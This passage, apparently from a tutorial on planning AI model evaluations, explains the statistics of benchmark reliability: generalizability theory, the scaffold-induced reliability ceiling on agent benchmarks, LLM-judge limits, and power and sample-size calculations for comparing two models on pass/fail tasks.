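Repeated attempts matter more for a paired difference than for a single score. Subtraction removes task difficulty but leaves the random variation between attempts from both sides, so that variation makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. If a treatment helps on every task about equally, $\sigma_a^2$ is close to zero, and another attempt at an existing task reduces the error nearly as much as an attempt at a new one. When the claim concerns a fixed list of tasks, only more attempts can reduce the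 error, because the choice of tasks adds none.

### Generalizability theory

The calculations so far concern the size of an average effect. A leaderboard is instead meant to rank models, so the evaluator wants to measure the spread between them. Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, covers both cases. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book.

An analyst first chooses the *object of measurement*, the things the scores are meant to distinguish, such as students in an exam or models on a leaderboard. Conditions that could have been different, such as the tasks, the scaffold or the judge, are called *facets*, and each is a possible source of error. The analyst then runs a "G-study", which estimates how much of the variance comes from the objects, each facet and their combinations. This is usually done with a mixed model that has a random intercept for each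 of these. A "D-study" then uses those variances to predict how reliable other designs would be.

Reliability is the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between objects:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance between objects' scores, with each score averaged over all acceptable conditions, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the errors that can change the objects' order. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and many testers want at least 0.8. A second, stricter coefficient for absolute scores also counts differences in task difficulty as error.

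The simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, where language models rate learners' responses, shows a D-study in numbers. The responses are the objects, with a variance of 1.089. The errors that can reorder them are 0.154 from the choice of model, 0.052 from the prompt, 0.072 from the combination of the two and 0.108 from run to run. With one prompt, one model and one run, the reliability is

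$$\frac{1.089}{1.089+0.154+0.052+0.072+0.108}=0.74.$$

Running one prompt with one model five times divides only the last number by five, which raises the reliability to 0.78. Running two prompts with each of two models takes four runs and gives a reliability of 0.88, because it halves the errors from the choice of model and from the prompt and divides the other two errors by four.

The answer again depends on the scope of the claim. With four prompts and three models as raters, the reliability is 0.93 for a claim about language models in general. It is 0.98 for a claim about only those three models, because their disagreements then count as part of what the panel measures.

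### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied this framework to 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The detailed results are for the first nine, where each benchmark has two or three scaffolds and most models lack results for some benchmark-scaffold combinations. The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic mixed model to the pass/fail results and calculated reliability separately for the complete system (a model with its scaffold) and the underlying model.

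| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

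Across all nine benchmarks, the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. With infinitely many tasks of the same kind, the reliability for models would rise by 0.097 on τ-bench Airline, the largest increase on any of the benchmarks, and by 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web.

The ceiling follows from the formula for model reliability. With $n$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds it is

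$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{s}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{ns}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/s}\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ measures how much some tasks suit some models better than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures the same for scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The scaffold term does not contain $n$, and neither does the model term $\sigma_b^2/m$ in the variance formula. Both terms arise because models respond differently to scaffolds. When a model changes scaffolds, its gain contains the difference between two model-scaffold effects, so $\sigma_b^2=2\sigma_{MA}^2$. These different responses make an average scaffold effect uncertain and make a ranking of models depend on the scaffold.

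For systems, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ moves to the numerator, because a good fit between model and scaffold is part of what a buyer pays for. Every remaining error term shrinks with more tasks, so the ceiling does not apply to systems.

The published reliability figures for models seem to describe a ranking based on a single scaffold, because they nearly equal the study's separate estimate of how well rankings from two scaffolds agree (0.151 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard). If so, averaging each model over two scaffolds would raise the reliability on GAIA from 0.32 to about 0.48, far more than adding any number of tasks could.

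The exact values are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate $\sigma_{MA}^2$. The 95% interval for the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds are also not a random sample, since most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. A low coefficient may also be due to the models rather than the benchmark. If the models are all about equally good, $\sigma_M^2$ is small and no benchmark of ordinary size will rank them reliably.

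A third claim is that one model is better than another across many kinds of agent work. For this claim the benchmark is a facet too, and some models do unusually well on some benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine. Spreading the tasks divides the benchmark error by nine but doesn't change the task error, which depends on the total number of tasks.

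Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still reach a reliability of about 0.71. Across 500 random draws of 15 tasks per benchmark, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks. The reliability projection assumes that the benchmarks are interchangeable, but CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best, and the pooled ranking becomes noticeably less reliable without it.

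When a language model grades the answers, the judge also limits reliability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. With one judge, reliability on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the systems answered, or 0.80 when the study counted only the six current judges. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, raised the limit to 0.99, but judges then favoured the first answer by 8.6 percentage points.

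### Power for two models on pass/fail tasks

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). With four models like those in the invented table, detecting a gain of 12.5 points takes about 30 tasks, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 186.

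For two models that each attempt every task once, the variance comes from the tasks on which their results differ, called discordant pairs. If a share $\pi$ of the tasks is discordant and the gap between the two pass rates is $\delta$, the variance of the paired difference is $\pi-\delta^2$, and the number of tasks needed for 80% power is

$$N^*=\frac{7.85\,(\pi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The same variance can be written with the pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' results:

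$$\pi-\delta^2=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

The more tasks both models pass or both fail, the fewer are discordant. The next table gives the formula's results for pass rates of 65% and 60%.

| Correlation | Discordant tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 1,468 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 1,028 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 735 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 294 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Kotawala warns against taking a sample size from a formula that includes the variance of only one model's score and multiplying it by $1-\rho$. This gives about half the tasks needed, for example 515 instead of 1,028 in the second row of the table.

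Before large language models were common, Card, Henderson and colleagues argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that experiments in natural language processing often lacked the statistical power to detect the improvements they reported because they were too small.

Kotawala tested the formula on three pairs of open models with gaps between 6 and 10 points. For each pair he calculated $N^*$, drew that many questions at random from the benchmark 1,000 times and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test detected the gap in 79.6% to 82.7% of the draws, close to the intended 80%. With a fifth fewer questions it detected the gap in about 70% of draws, and with a fifth more, about 88%. This confirms the arithmetic, but it was an easy check because the gap and correlation used in the formula came from the same questions, whereas someone planning a real evaluation has to guess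 both.

He then compared $N^*$ with the number of questions in public benchmarks. On an older leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between five models had too few questions for the gap they displayed. No comparison with a gap of 2 points or less had enough questions, and every comparison with a gap above 5 points did. MMLU-Pro had too few questions for four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten, and for six once he allowed for clustering by subject, which multiplies $N^*$ by the design effect. A Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons would multiply $N^*$ by 2.1.

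A gap can be significant and still fall short of this standard. Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible sentence endings. On 544 questions, only one of the two models was right, Gemma on 295 and Llama on 249, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.049. $N^*$ is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark. If the true gap equals the observed one, a repetition with the same number of new questions would be significant only about half the time.

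### Planning from a pilot

The evaluator usually estimates the variances from a small trial run, in which a few models attempt each of a sample of tasks two or three times. The estimates come from the mean squares or a mixed model, and the evaluator puts them into the formulas. Each model needs at least two attempts per task, because with only one the evaluator cannot separate luck from lasting differences between cells.

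Variance estimates from a small pilot can be very poor. If task effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from eight task means runs from 0.44 to 4.1 times the estimate. The number of tasks needed is proportional to that variance, so the 30 tasks calculated for the invented table could be anything from 13 to 123. With a pilot of 20 tasks the range is 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate, and with 50 tasks it is 0.70 to 1.55. It is safer to plan with a value from the upper half of the range.

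Small pilots are less reliable when large gains are rare. If a pilot happens to include no tasks with large gains, it may show almost no variation between tasks, and the formula would then give a required sample of only a couple of tasks.

Luck is easier to estimate. Zhou and colleagues used two or three attempts at each problem in one half of their set to predict the variance factor for the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, against 0.16 with all five attempts, so most of the error came from the choice of problems.

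Variance between models is the hardest to estimate precisely. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance in how severely the three models rated was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The tutorial suggests reporting such intervals, or treating the models as fixed and limiting the claims to those models. For the same reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* plans with the smallest detectable difference instead of the reliability coefficient. That difference depends only on error variances, which the paper's data determined to within about 7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate.

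A pilot should be used to estimate the variances but not the effect size. Kotawala recommends deciding in advance on the smallest gap that would matter, because planning around an observed gap near zero can call for an impractical number of questions. On one benchmark, two models differed by a single question out of 1,267, and detecting a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

When a design has several models, gaps in the table or pass/fail scores, the evaluator can use simulation instead of the formulas. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing which brands language models recommend, suggests simulation for repeated queries because they are not independent observations. The evaluator assumes an effect and a set of variances, generates many artificial tables, fits the mixed model planned for the real data to each one, and counts how often the effect is significant.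 Repeating the simulation with variances from both ends of their intervals shows how much the plan depends on the pilot. The plan must also include enough data for its test to be able to reach significance, which for a sign-flip test means at least six repositories.

An evaluator who cannot trust the pilot may prefer to add tasks until the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. Kotawala describes a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. In his simulations, it had a false-positive rate of about 4% and needed, on average, about twice as many tasks as a test whose sample size was fixed in advance.
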